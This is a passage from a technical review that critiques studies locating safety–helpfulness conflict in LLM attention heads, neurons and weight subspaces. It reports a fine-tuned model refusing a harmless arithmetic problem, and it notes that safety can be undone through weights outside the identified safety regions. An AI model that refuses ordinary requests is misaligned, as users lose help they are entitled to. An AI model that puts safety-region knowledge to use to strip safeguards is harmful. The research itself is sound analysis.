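| 100% | 36.78 | 36.78 |

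Llama's large loss in general average comes from training all the attention heads together, and no single quarter of them accounts for it. The average stayed at 57.83 when the three quarters with the highest conflict scores were trained, and fell to 36.78 only when the lowest-scoring quarter was added. If a few high-conflict heads caused most of the damage, training the top three quarters should have hurt about as much as training every head, because those quarters include all the high-conflict heads.

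Qwen's results also can't be explained by adding up the effects of individual heads. After training on any one of the three higher-conflict quarters of heads, Qwen scored between 30 and 36 per cent on GSM8K. After training on a random quarter, it scored 71.4 per cent, even though a random quarter draws about equally from all four quarters and so takes most of its heads from those three.

The nature of the loss may explain this. The two mathematics tests account for 78 per cent of the drop in Llama's general average when all heads were trained, and for nearly all of the drop in Qwen's. In the examples that Cai and colleagues print, the damaged model answers two problems without showing its steps, getting one wrong (66 instead of 81) and the other right, and refuses to calculate a babysitter's pay in a third. A model that has stopped writing out its steps, or has started refusing math problems,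 can lose most of its GSM8K score without losing any ability to do arithmetic. Cai and colleagues take the refusal as a sign that high-conflict heads keep the boundary between safe and unsafe requests precise, but they do not count how often the model refuses such problems.

### Whether the gradients oppose each other

O is a simple function of the cosine, so one can recover the cosine from O. Sorting the heads by O alone gives the following average cosines.

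| Quarter of heads | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most opposed | −0.26 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Second | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Third | +0.10 | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| Least opposed | +0.34 | +0.18 | +0.32 |

The average cosine over all heads is slightly above zero in every model, so in a typical head the safety and utility gradients are nearly at right angles, and about as many heads show mild agreement as mild opposition. A cosine of −0.26 is real opposition by the standards of the vision studies, and all the query heads in a model are the same size, so size can't explain why some stand out. But Cai and colleagues did not run the controls that multitask research suggests, such as comparing two batches of harmful prompts or two unrelated objectives, so it is unclear how much of the spread has to do with safety.

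Opposition alone also predicted damage poorly. Cai and colleagues calculated the points of general ability lost for each point of safety gained, and the same ratio for MMLU alone. They then correlated these ratios with the average scores of the four buckets, using O, S and C in turn.

| Score | Llama, MMLU cost | Llama, general cost | Qwen, MMLU cost | Qwen, general cost | Mistral, MMLU cost | Mistral, general cost |
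|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | −0.13 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| S | 0.96 | 0.99 | −0.10 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

C is the most consistent of the three, which supports combining the two parts. In Llama, O had no useful relation to the drop in MMLU score, although the utility gradients came from MMLU questions. Each correlation uses only four points, so even with no real relationship it would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. A correlation at least as strong as Qwen's 0.73, in either direction, would then occur 27 per cent of the time.

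The published averages also suggest that opposition and sensitivity are largely unrelated. In Llama, the average of C over all heads is 0.82, which equals the average of O times the average of S, as expected if O and S are uncorrelated. The match is nearly as exact in Qwen and Mistral. Heads whose gradients clash therefore appear no more likely than others to be heads that MMLU depends on.

If opposing gradients cause the gap in general ability between training the highest- and lowest-conflict quarters of heads, then PCGrad, which removes the opposing part of a gradient, should close it. When Cai and colleagues repeated their experiments with PCGrad, the gap shrank from 13.3 to 1.6 points in Mistral and from 5.3 to 2.8 in Llama, but stayed at 18.5 in Qwen. Qwen's gap is almost entirely in mathematics, and PCGrad's utility gradients again came from MMLU, so PCGrad may not have corrected a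 conflict with mathematics. With all of Llama's heads trained, PCGrad kept the general average at 59.71, nearly as high as training only the lowest-conflict quarter without PCGrad, so here too most of the loss could be avoided without choosing heads.

### The map of the scores

Cai and colleagues plot C for every head as a heat map. In all three models, high scores cluster in the middle-to-deep layers, at about layers 10 to 25. Only a few heads in each of those layers score high, and these heads differ between models. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, they also report that the earliest and final layers generally score lower.

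The cluster is broad, since layers 10 to 25 are half of the 32 layers in Llama and Mistral and more than half of the 28 in Qwen. The sparseness is also partly due to the formula. An exponential widens the gaps at the top of any ranking, so a few heads would stand out even if importance rose evenly from one head to the next. The averages show no sharp break. In Llama the quarters average 1.27, 0.88, 0.67 and 0.47, and the top quarter holds 39 per cent of the total score, compared with 25 per cent under an even spread.

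The map shows only the product of O and S, so the middle layers could stand out because gradients oppose each other there, because MMLU depends on heads there, or both. Comparing heads within a layer is more informative than comparing layers. Differences between layers may come entirely from their inputs, as shown earlier, but all the query matrices in a layer receive the same hidden states, so inputs cannot easily explain why one head differs from its neighbour.

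### Recalibrating on arithmetic

This kind of map is most useful if it stays the same when the calibration set changes. Cai and colleagues rebuilt the map twice, once with 100 MMLU questions instead of 500 and once with 100 GSM8K problems, and trained each new quarter in turn. The table gives the general average after training.

| Quarter | Llama, 500 MMLU | Llama, 100 MMLU | Llama, 100 GSM8K | Qwen, 500 MMLU | Qwen, 100 MMLU | Qwen, 100 GSM8K |
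|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest conflict | 56.02 | 55.61 | 59.42 | 54.83 | 73.89 | 73.05 |
| Second | 57.27 | 57.94 | 58.42 | 52.95 | 64.94 | 76.00 |
| Third | 58.71 | 59.05 | 62.05 | 53.90 | 72.73 | 61.19 |
| Lowest conflict | 61.34 | 63.18 | 54.71 | 73.29 | 74.71 | 72.56 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that 100 MMLU questions are enough. This looks right for Llama. For Qwen, the lowest-conflict quarter of heads still scores best, but the highest-conflict quarter, supposedly the risky one, almost ties with it. Its score rose from 54.83 to 73.89 with the smaller MMLU sample.

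With GSM8K problems, the order does not hold. Llama's lowest-conflict quarter of heads became the worst of the four and scored only 63.4 per cent on GSM8K itself, against 83.4 for the third quarter. In Qwen, the second quarter was best. Cai and colleagues blame the way they measure sensitivity. Reasoning takes many steps, and when they switch off one head, others can often compensate, so a head that matters for reasoning gets a low sensitivity score. Training then alters a quarter of the heads at once, and the others can no longer compensate.

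This is plausible, but it weakens the method more than Cai and colleagues acknowledge, because it means that switching off single heads can give a wrong prediction of what happens when many are trained. Chance could also explain the results. GSM8K and MATH each supplied 500 test questions, so the score from a single run is always a multiple of 0.2 per cent, while an average of three runs usually is not. All 32 mathematics scores in the two recalibrations with 100 examples are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each came from a single run. The six mathematics scores of the lowest-conflict quarters in the main comparison are also multiples of 0.2, although Cai and colleagues describe them as averages over three runs. Qwen's GSM8K score swings by 40 points between buckets, so luck could strongly affect results from single runs.

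Where safety and utility conflict inside a model depends on how utility is measured. The locations found using MMLU differ from those found using arithmetic, and nobody has located the conflict using people's judgments of helpfulness. Cai and colleagues also warn that locations identified before training may become outdated as the weights change.

### Other matrices, objectives and models

In January, Cai and colleagues listed their method's restriction to query matrices as a limitation. The version they published in July 2026 at the computational linguistics conference ACL extends the method to key and value matrices. A group of query heads may share one key matrix and one value matrix, so they score each shared matrix by combining the scores of its query heads.

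| Key and value matrices trained | Llama general | Qwen general | Mistral general |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.37 | 65.98 | 32.79 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 18.97 | 60.08 | 22.97 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 45.61 | 68.16 | 24.33 |

In Mistral, training only the lowest-conflict quarter did much worse than training everything, although Cai and colleagues write that it consistently does better. It made Mistral safer, but the model lost 0.44 points of general ability for each point of safety gained, compared with 0.23 when all the matrices were trained. Even in Llama, where the ranking worked, training the lowest-conflict quarter lowered general ability by 20 points, whereas training the corresponding query matrices lowered it by 5. The choice of matrices can therefore matter more than the choice of heads.

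The ACL version also reports results for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In Llama, training only the quarter of heads with the least conflict gave a general average of 63.44, against 59.39 for training all heads. In Qwen, the two averages were almost equal. The Mistral result can't be used as evidence because six of its seven test scores match the earlier supervised run to the second decimal, which suggests a copying error. The experiment did not include a random or high-conflict quarter for comparison, so the gain in Llama may again come from training fewer heads.

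The last model added is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Its general average was 73.11 before training, 66.94 after training all heads, 68.60 after training only the highest-conflict quarter, and 71.67 after training only the lowest-conflict quarter. This order is expected, but the test again doesn't include training a random quarter of heads for comparison. Cai and colleagues mention preliminary signs that conflict is also local in MLPs, which hold most of a transformer's weights, but they give no numbers.

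### Heads and layers on which refusal depends

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a network that produce refusals. Their results don't show where harmlessness conflicts with helpfulness, although people often cite them alongside CAST as evidence that safety is local. A model can depend on a head for refusal even if that head has no effect on helpfulness.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, switched off the heads of two chat models one at a time. Only a few heads had a large effect on refusals, and most had almost none. In Llama 2, disabling the important heads barely changed scores on five standard tests of reading and reasoning. Because these heads matter for safety but little for utility, CAST's formula would give them low conflict scores. If both studies are right, the safety heads are mostly not where the two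 objectives conflict.

These heads also aren't necessarily the parts of the model that safety training changes. When Zhou and colleagues put the original base model's attention weights into the chat model, it remained nearly as safe as before. They infer that much of what these heads do comes from pretraining. Gradient conflict concerns the weights that safety training changes, and those may be outside these heads.

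*Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) studies something closer to a conflict between the objectives. It searches for heads that treat a harmless request as dangerous too early, using 30 pairs of requests with the same verb and sentence structure, such as killing a process and killing a person. A head that reacts to the verb alone helps the model refuse the dangerous request but also makes it refuse the harmless one, so the same activity supports harmlessness and reduces helpfulness. CAST was calibrated without harmless look-alikes, so it could not single out such a head.

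Studies of whole layers mostly point to the middle of the network. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies a few adjacent middle layers that are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. *Panacea* (2025) compares several such studies of Llama 2 7B and finds that most of them point to the early and middle layers. But *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), a study of reasoning models, finds the most influential refusal heads in the lower layers, mostly outside the range where CAST's scores peak.

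The middle layers may be where a model detects danger. Detecting danger serves both objectives, so the importance of these layers is not evidence of conflict. The direction of a layer's influence also matters. According to *SLDR* (2026), strengthening some layers makes a model refuse more and strengthening others makes it refuse less, and earlier methods of ranking layers do not explicitly separate the two effects. CAST does not separate them either, because it records only the size of the change in refusal rate when a head is turned off, not whether the rate rises or falls.

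Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether such locations stay the same when the calibration data change. They repeated four published methods, including the one for safety layers, on up to ten sets of harmful requests. In the first stage of the safety-layer method, models consistently began to separate harmful from ordinary requests in similar middle layers. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the second stage, which uses over-refusal to identify the exact layers, and three datasets did not lead to the same set of layers.

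For individual weights, they divided the number marked as important on all ten datasets by the number marked on at least one. The result ranged from 0.28 to 0.72, depending on the model and the settings, and fell to between 0.15 and 0.37 once they left out weights that also mattered for ordinary requests. They call this low to moderate overlap and doubt that a stable safety region exists. That seems a little harsh, since ten random selections of one per cent of the weights would share almost none. The results are consistent with a shared core of weights plus many others that vary with the dataset, much as CAST's buckets depend on whether MMLU or GSM8K is used.

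The location also varies with the architecture. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly each weight affects the safety of a model's answers. In ordinary models, many of the critical weights were in the value matrices and MLPs of the middle layers. In mixture-of-experts models, they were mostly in the MLPs of the late layers. Their mixture-of-experts models included a Qwen3-30B-A3B model, the type on which Cai and colleagues tested CAST. A study that scores only attention heads in such a model would miss most of the safety-critical weights, and the worst conflict could be among them.

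### Transplanting layers from a tuned model

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, took a different approach and copied activations between two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart. The prompts were 80 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each pair Chaudhury measured how much more probable the model finds the preferred answer y⁺ than the rejected answer y⁻, given the prompt x:

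$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^{+} \mid x) - \log p(y^{-} \mid x)$$

Chaudhury then replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with those of the tuned model and measured the margin again. The margin grew most when the replaced layer was in the middle of the network. Copying the base model's hidden states into the tuned model changed little, and so did replacing the hidden states with random noise.

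A LASSO regression then tested at which layers the distance between the two models' hidden states predicts the effect of the transplant. LASSO sets the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero, and only layer 8 of the 16 remained. Its coefficient was −0.18, so larger differences at that layer went with smaller gains, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the layer holds the preference signal. Four directions in activation space reproduced nearly the whole effect of a transplant at layer 9. How surprising that is depends on how much of the variation those directions contain, for which the paper gives two figures, about 15 per cent and 98.6 per cent.

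The transplant also gives only a rough location. The hidden state at layer 8 contains the results of all the earlier layers, so copying it brings over the first half of the tuned model's computation, and the base model's later layers complete it. A peak in the middle may only mean that the middle is the best place to switch from one model to the other.

Chaudhury acknowledges that the evidence comes from one pair of small models and part of one dataset. The larger problem for studying conflict is that the 80 pairs mix helpfulness with harmlessness, so the margin shows only whether a layer carries human preferences in general. Running the transplant separately on the helpfulness pairs and the harmlessness pairs would show whether any layer's tuned activations raise the margin for one and lower it for the other.

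## Do the two objectives compete for the same neurons?

CAST's published scores cover only attention heads, but two groups have compared the MLP neurons that matter for helpfulness with those that matter for harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova studied reward models, while Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied models that write answers. Both groups found a large overlap and concluded that the shared neurons must activate differently for the two objectives.

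### What a reward model does

A reward model scores answers in place of human raters during reinforcement learning, which involves far more answers than people could read. Developers usually build one from a pretrained language model by replacing the output matrix with a single row of weights, so it produces a score for a finished answer instead of text.

The training loss, given earlier, depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers. If the better answer scores 2.0 and the worse one 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The model in effect gives the better answer a probability of σ(1.5), or 82 per cent, of being preferred, and the loss is 0.20. Adding ten to both scores would not change the loss. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher.

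A reward model is a convenient place to look for the conflict because it combines both objectives into one score. It has to score a refusal either above or below a compliant answer. Preference data can force the same choice. *Helpful or Safe?* examines UltraFeedback, a dataset whose raw labels rate each answer on four qualities. A widely used version reduces these ratings to one preference per pair of answers, so anyone who trains on it also adopts its choice of which objective takes priority when the two conflict.

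### What mixed training costs

Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They started from six small pretrained models, three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and three of Hugging Face's SmolLM2. They trained each one separately on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons, and both, using three random seeds for each combination. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs of the kind each reward model was trained on.

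| Starting model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |

Mixed training gave lower accuracy than training on either objective alone at every model size. It fell 5.9 points below the lower of the two single-objective figures in the 135-million-parameter model, but only 0.6 points below it in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues also found in 2022 that larger preference models handled a mixture better. Even the largest model here is much smaller than a current assistant, so the accuracy loss that the neurons are supposed to explain may be close to zero at realistic sizes.

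The models also took 25 tests from three public benchmarks, eight classed as harmlessness tests and 17 as helpfulness tests. The harmlessness-only models preferred the refusal on 98.7 per cent of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but preferred the answer on only 5.8 per cent of its safe prompts. The helpfulness-only models scored 11.5 and 91.4 per cent. A model that always prefers refusals, or always prefers answers, would total 100 across the two tests, and both kinds of single-objective model came close to that. The mixed models scored 86.1 and 63.9, a total of 150. They had at least partly learned to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, which the single-objective models had no reason to learn.

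Tanwar and Anatasova summarize the loss with a retention score, which reaches 1 only if the mixed model still gets right everything the single-objective models got right. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests, with wide variation. Retention was 0.87 for refusing offensive requests but 0.33 on Do Not Answer, another set of prompts that call for a refusal.

The helpfulness figure probably overstates the loss. Retention was 0.96 on AlpacaEval Hard, a hard set of ordinary instructions. It was 0.24 on an adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often looks better at a glance. The harmlessness-only models scored between 70 and 79 per cent on that part of LLMBar, and the helpfulness-only models between 19 and 32. But on AlpacaEval Hard, the harmlessness-only models scored only 8 to 25 per cent. A simple preference for the less forthcoming answer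 would explain both results, and losing that preference would lower the retention score as if the model had lost ability.

### Counting the shared neurons

To find the neurons behind each objective, Tanwar and Atanasova ranked neurons by mean activation and treated the most active as the most important. They then measured overlap as the number of neurons selected in both models divided by the number selected in either.

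The neurons selected in the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models overlapped by about 50 per cent. If the two sets are equally large, each shares two thirds of its neurons with the other. Random sets with the same proportion of neurons from each layer overlapped by 30 per cent. Two random halves of a layer would overlap by a third, so the selected neurons must make up nearly half of the layers in which most of them lie.

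The random comparison corrects for layers but not for how active a neuron generally is, so a neuron that responds strongly to almost any English text will rank high for every objective. Reward models of the same size also started from the same pretrained network, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward models inherit representations from the language model they start from.

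Two of Tanwar and Atanasova's results suggest that general activity explains much of the overlap. First, the harmlessness-only models shared about 50 per cent of their neurons with the mixed models, no more than with the helpfulness-only models, even though the mixed models had trained on harmlessness data and the helpfulness-only models had not. Second, activations hardly differed between preferred and rejected answers, so a neuron's average activation may be a poor guide to its effect on the choice between them. Ranking the neurons of the pretrained model before any reward training would test this explanation. If that list also overlapped with the others by 50 per cent, the overlap would be unrelated to helpfulness or harmlessness.

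### Switching neurons off

Overlap alone does not show that the shared neurons affect the model's behavior. To check, researchers usually ablate the chosen neurons, setting their activations to zero on every token, and repeat the tests. But zero can be far from a neuron's normal value, so ablation may damage a model by putting it in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

Zeroing removes the most from neurons with the largest activations, which are the same neurons that rank highest by mean activation. Tanwar and Atanasova chose this ranking over one based on how much training changed each neuron because ablating the top-ranked neurons had the largest effect, so their test favoured the ranking they chose. They also tried replacing activations with their averages, which is in principle a gentler intervention, but the results were too erratic to use. For one model, the reported accuracy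 was 34 per cent with a spread of 43.

In the harmlessness-only models, switching off the top neurons lowered the score on XSTest's unsafe prompts from 98.7 to 71.2 per cent and raised the score on its safe prompts from 5.8 to 32.8. In the helpfulness-only models, the scores moved in the opposite directions. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that the neurons promote their own objective and inhibit the opposing one. A simpler explanation is that switching off the neurons weakened the harmlessness-only models' strong preference for refusals. Each item compares two answers, so a model with no preference would score about 50 per cent, and both of these models' scores moved towards 50. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that switching off the neurons compressed the reward scores towards zero, which is consistent with this explanation.

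The table shows the change in the mixed models' accuracy, in points, after separately switching off the neurons on both single-objective lists and those on only one.

| Test | Baseline | Shared off | Harmlessness-only off | Helpfulness-only off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive requests, should refuse | 88.3 | −23.1 | −3.8 | +0.4 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 87.3 | −25.5 | −5.0 | −0.8 |
| XSTest, should respond | 62.3 | −5.8 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
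| RM-Bench safety, should respond | 55.3 | −2.3 | +9.7 | −1.9 |
| All eight harmlessness tests | 61.0 | −10.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| All 17 helpfulness tests | 50.5 | −4.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Judging by the averages, the shared neurons matter a great deal and the others hardly at all. The 50 per cent overlap makes the shared group about twice as large as either of the others, but size alone would not explain a gap this wide. The figures support Tanwar and Atanasova's conclusion that the shared neurons are critical to the mixed model's behaviour.

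The results are much weaker evidence that the two objectives conflict in those neurons. Switching off the shared neurons made the models worse at refusing and slightly worse at responding. It lowered the score on AlpacaEval Hard by 21 points, from 94, and raised the score on one adversarial part of LLMBar by 15 points, from 20.5. Nearly all these changes are again towards 50 per cent, as one would expect from switching off neurons that carry the reward signal in general.

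The harmlessness-only neurons seem more involved in a trade-off. Without them, the models did worse on every test of refusal and better on both tests of responding to safe prompts. The average of −1.2 obscures this because two of the eight "harmlessness" tests reward answering, and the gains on those two cancel most of the losses on the other six. So at least some of the neurons that push the mixed model towards refusal at the expense of helpfulness are not shared by the two objectives.

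Differences between models do not fit the competition account either. If competition for the top neurons lowered accuracy, one might expect the models that depend on them most to lose the most from mixed training. Switching off the top neurons of the mixed SmolLM2-1.7B lowered its accuracy on the harmlessness tests by 27.6 points, the largest drop of any model, yet this model lost the least from mixed training. GPT-2 small dropped by only 4.3 points when its top neurons were switched off, but it lost much more from mixed training. The comparison is imperfect because better models have more accuracy to lose.

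### Copying activations between models

Activation patching tests more directly whether the objectives need different activity from the same neurons. Researchers run one model on a text, record the activations of certain neurons and insert them into another model as it processes the same text. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 in the helpfulness-only model, 0.5 in the harmlessness-only model and 1 in the mixed model. Inserting the 2 raises its activation in the mixed model and inserting the 0.5 lowers it, so the two patches should change behaviour in opposite directions. If the neuron had the same function in both single-objective models, the patches should have similar effects.

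Tanwar and Atanasova patched each group of neurons from each of the two single-objective models into the mixed model. They scored the group +1 when the two patches moved accuracy on a test in the same direction, −1 when the patches moved it in opposite directions, and 0 when neither had an effect. The scores reported here are averages over models and tests.

| Patched neurons | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
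|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, as a control for shared | +0.375 | +0.088 |
| Found on one list only | +0.375 | +0.029 |
| Random, as a control for these | 0.000 | +0.019 |

On the harmlessness tests, the shared-neuron result is good evidence that the two patches have opposing effects. If every patch had some effect, a score of −0.5 means the two patches disagreed in three quarters of cases, while patches to random neurons agreed in about 69 per cent. General damage from patching should produce agreement, so it cannot explain the negative score.

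The average scores on the helpfulness tests, −0.039 and +0.088, could easily be due to chance. Six models and 17 tests give 102 comparisons, and if each were a coin toss, the average would fall within 0.1 of zero about two thirds of the time. The score also ignores the size of a change, so a 0.1-point change counts as much as a 20-point change.

Opposite effects also do not prove that the two objectives are incompatible inside a neuron. The patches come from models that almost always prefer refusal or almost always prefer compliance, and copying from either pulls the mixed model towards that extreme. A good mixed model needs neither extreme, and could use the same neuron for both objectives by making it active on dangerous requests and inactive on harmless ones. Showing a conflict would require finding that the two objectives require different activity from the neuron on the same prompt.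 Neither this study nor that of Chen and colleagues measured gradients, which might have shown whether training on one objective changes the neuron's weights in a way that harms the other.

All the training data came from HH-RLHF, and the choice of data can change what a study finds inside a reward model. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a forum post, examines a model that produces 19 labelled scores for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, and then combines them. Only one of the 19 scores predicted human judgments better than chance on HH-RLHF, but 17 or 18 did on RewardBench and another structured dataset.

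### Safety neurons in models that write answers

Developers ship the assistant, not the reward model that scored its answers in training. The assistant has its own weights, so it may not resolve the conflict in the same neurons. Chen and colleagues looked for the neurons in models that generate answers, starting from Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

They fine-tuned each model on ordinary conversations and then used DPO on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. Both stages used (IA)³, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a multiplier for each neuron's activation. After training, a neuron still adds the same vector to the hidden state, scaled by a different amount, so it is reasonable to compare the same neuron across two models. Tanwar and Atanasova trained all the weights, so a neuron's role could differ between their models.

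Chen and colleagues scored each neuron by how much safety training changed its activity on the same text:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(a_i^{\text{before}}(t) - a_i^{\text{after}}(t)\big)^2}$$

Here a_i(t) is the activation of neuron i at token t, and N is the number of tokens in the generated answers. Unlike mean activation, this score is low for neurons that are always active but that training does not change. The researchers called the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores safety neurons. They make up 5.7 per cent of all MLP neurons in Llama 2, 4.4 per cent in Mistral and 2.9 per cent in Gemma. The lists of safety neurons from models trained with different random seeds overlapped by more than 95 per cent.

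To test these neurons, the researchers had to patch whole answers. At each step they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far, copied its safety neurons' activations into the model without safety training, let that model choose the next token, and repeated. A separately trained model scored how dangerous each answer was, with lower scores meaning safer answers. On BeaverTails, a set of risky questions, patching lowered Llama 2's score from −2.4 to −12.0, compared with −11.8 for the safety-trained model. Patching as many random neurons as safety neurons in each layer had no effect.

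Chen and colleagues write that patching restores over 90 per cent of the safety performance, and they give the same figure in their 2025 version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. The 2024 results are more modest when measured as a share of the improvement from safety training. Across three models and four sets of prompts, the fine-tuned models recovered between 67 and 104 per cent of that improvement, with an average of 84 per cent, and exceeded 90 per cent in three of the twelve cases. That is still a large effect for so few neurons. But the number of safety neurons depends on how they are defined. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that are consistently crucial for handling harmful requests and put their share at less than 1 per cent.

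### The overlap as an explanation of the trade-off

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search with the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. About 15,000 of the top 20,000 neurons were the same as before. Two sets of 20,000 neurons drawn uniformly at random from Llama 2 would share about 1,100. The neuron rankings for safety and helpfulness were also strongly correlated across several datasets. Both correlated much less with the rankings for reasoning and for extracting information from text.

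This control, which Tanwar and Atanasova's study lacks, suggests that the overlap is not simply a list of neurons that any training would change. But one of the two reasoning datasets has only 984 pairs, against more than 42,000 in each half of HH-RLHF, and such a short training run may not change the neurons enough to rank them reliably. Chen and colleagues attribute an odd result in Gemma to a small dataset. The two halves of HH-RLHF also share a format and conversational style, which may explain some of the common changes.

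They tested the shared neurons by patching between the safety-trained and helpfulness-trained models. Higher danger scores are worse, and higher helpfulness scores are better.

| Model | Helpfulness activations into safety model: danger | Same patch: helpfulness | Safety activations into helpfulness model: danger | Same patch: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
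| Mistral | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

Every patch improved one behaviour and worsened the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training reduces helpfulness (the "alignment tax") because the two objectives need different activation patterns in the same neurons.

The results are more consistent than those from the reward models, and they hold for helpfulness as well as safety. Safety activations made the helpfulness models much safer and only slightly less helpful, although the two scales are not directly comparable. Strict competition for neurons might still produce this pattern, but so might a network in which most of the shared neurons can support safety with little loss of helpfulness.

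The explanation has a more basic problem. The shared neurons are three quarters of the set that carries most of the effect of safety training, so copying them from one model to another transfers most of that effect and naturally makes the receiving model behave like the donor. For this test, Chen and colleagues do not report a comparison with neurons that only one objective uses. If patching those neurons had the same effect per neuron, sharing would not be the cause of the trade-off.

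The training method may also have caused some of the sharing. (IA)³ can only turn existing neurons up or down, so both objectives have to rely on what those neurons already respond to. Full fine-tuning can also change what a neuron responds to, which might give the two objectives separate neurons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how full fine-tuning would affect their results. Tanwar and Atanasova did use it and still found an overlap, but with the less selective ranking. An experiment with full fine-tuning, a change-based score and an unrelated objective for comparison would be more convincing than either study.

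Zhao and colleagues offer a hint that some separation is possible. They report that a training method that keeps safety neurons apart from "foundation neurons", which support the model's general abilities, preserves safety when users later fine-tune the model for other tasks. Their result concerns utility rather than human judgments of helpfulness, so it does not contradict the overlap Chen and colleagues found.

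### How deep the neurons lie

Tanwar and Atanasova divided each network into early, middle and late thirds. In all three kinds of reward model, the selected neurons were mostly in the late third. In Llama 2 and Mistral, Chen and colleagues found safety neurons across many layers but mainly in the deep ones, with the lower-ranked neurons closer to the middle. In Gemma, by contrast, the safety neurons were mainly in the first and last layers, and the highest-ranked ones were in the shallower layers.

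The late layers may lead partly because of how neurons are scored. Activations often grow with depth in a transformer, and both scores use raw activations, so a late neuron can outrank an early one without mattering more. Dividing each neuron's score by its typical activation would correct for this. Chen and colleagues' patching results are stronger evidence that the highest-scoring neurons matter, because the effect shrank quickly when they patched lower-ranked groups of the same size. But they chose those groups by rank, not by layer, so the experiment cannot show whether late neurons have a larger effect than early ones.

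## Do safety and utility occupy separate subspaces of the weights?

Training can change a layer along a direction that involves thousands of neurons, each only slightly. The neuron studies would miss such a change because they were designed to rank single neurons. Several groups have therefore looked for subspaces of the weights. If safety depended on one set of directions and ordinary skills on another, developers could fine-tune a model for a new task without changing the safety directions.

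Wei, Huang and colleagues did much to establish the idea that safety and utility occupy separate subspaces in their 2024 paper *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored each weight by how much removing it would change the loss or a layer's output, separately for harmful and ordinary requests, and ran a similar search over directions. Removing the sparse regions they identified made the model less safe. But freezing those regions during later fine-tuning did not keep the model safe, so training could evidently undo safety through other weights.

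### Splitting an update into ranked directions

A weight matrix W turns an input vector h into an output Wh. Subtracting the matrix before training from the matrix after training gives the update Δ. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any such matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each piece responds to one input pattern v_i by adding a multiple of one output pattern u_i, scaled by the strength σ_i. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the output patterns. The sum of the squared strengths is the update's squared norm, which these papers call its energy. If an update has strengths 3, 1 and 1, its first piece holds 9/11 of the energy. The number of non-zero strengths is the rank. Researchers also loosely call a matrix low-rank when a few pieces hold nearly all of its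 energy.

To compare a second update with the first, we can form a matrix U_k whose columns are the first k output patterns of Δ. Multiplying the second update by P_k = U_kU_kᵀ keeps only the part whose outputs are combinations of those patterns, and multiplying it by I − P_k keeps the rest.

One can also compare two sets of directions with each other. If Q₁ holds k₁ directions at right angles and Q₂ holds k₂, their overlap is

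$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|Q_1^{\top} Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The overlap is 0 when the two sets are at right angles and 1 when the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger. Two random sets in a space of d dimensions overlap by max(k₁, k₂)/d on average. With 4,096 dimensions, chance alone would make two sets of 20 directions overlap by about 0.5 per cent, but a set of 20 and a set of 2,000 by about 49 per cent.

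This measure leaves out a lot. The table compares the update uvᵀ with four others, where u and z are orthogonal output patterns and v and w are orthogonal input patterns.

| Other update | Inner product with uvᵀ | Overlap of output directions |
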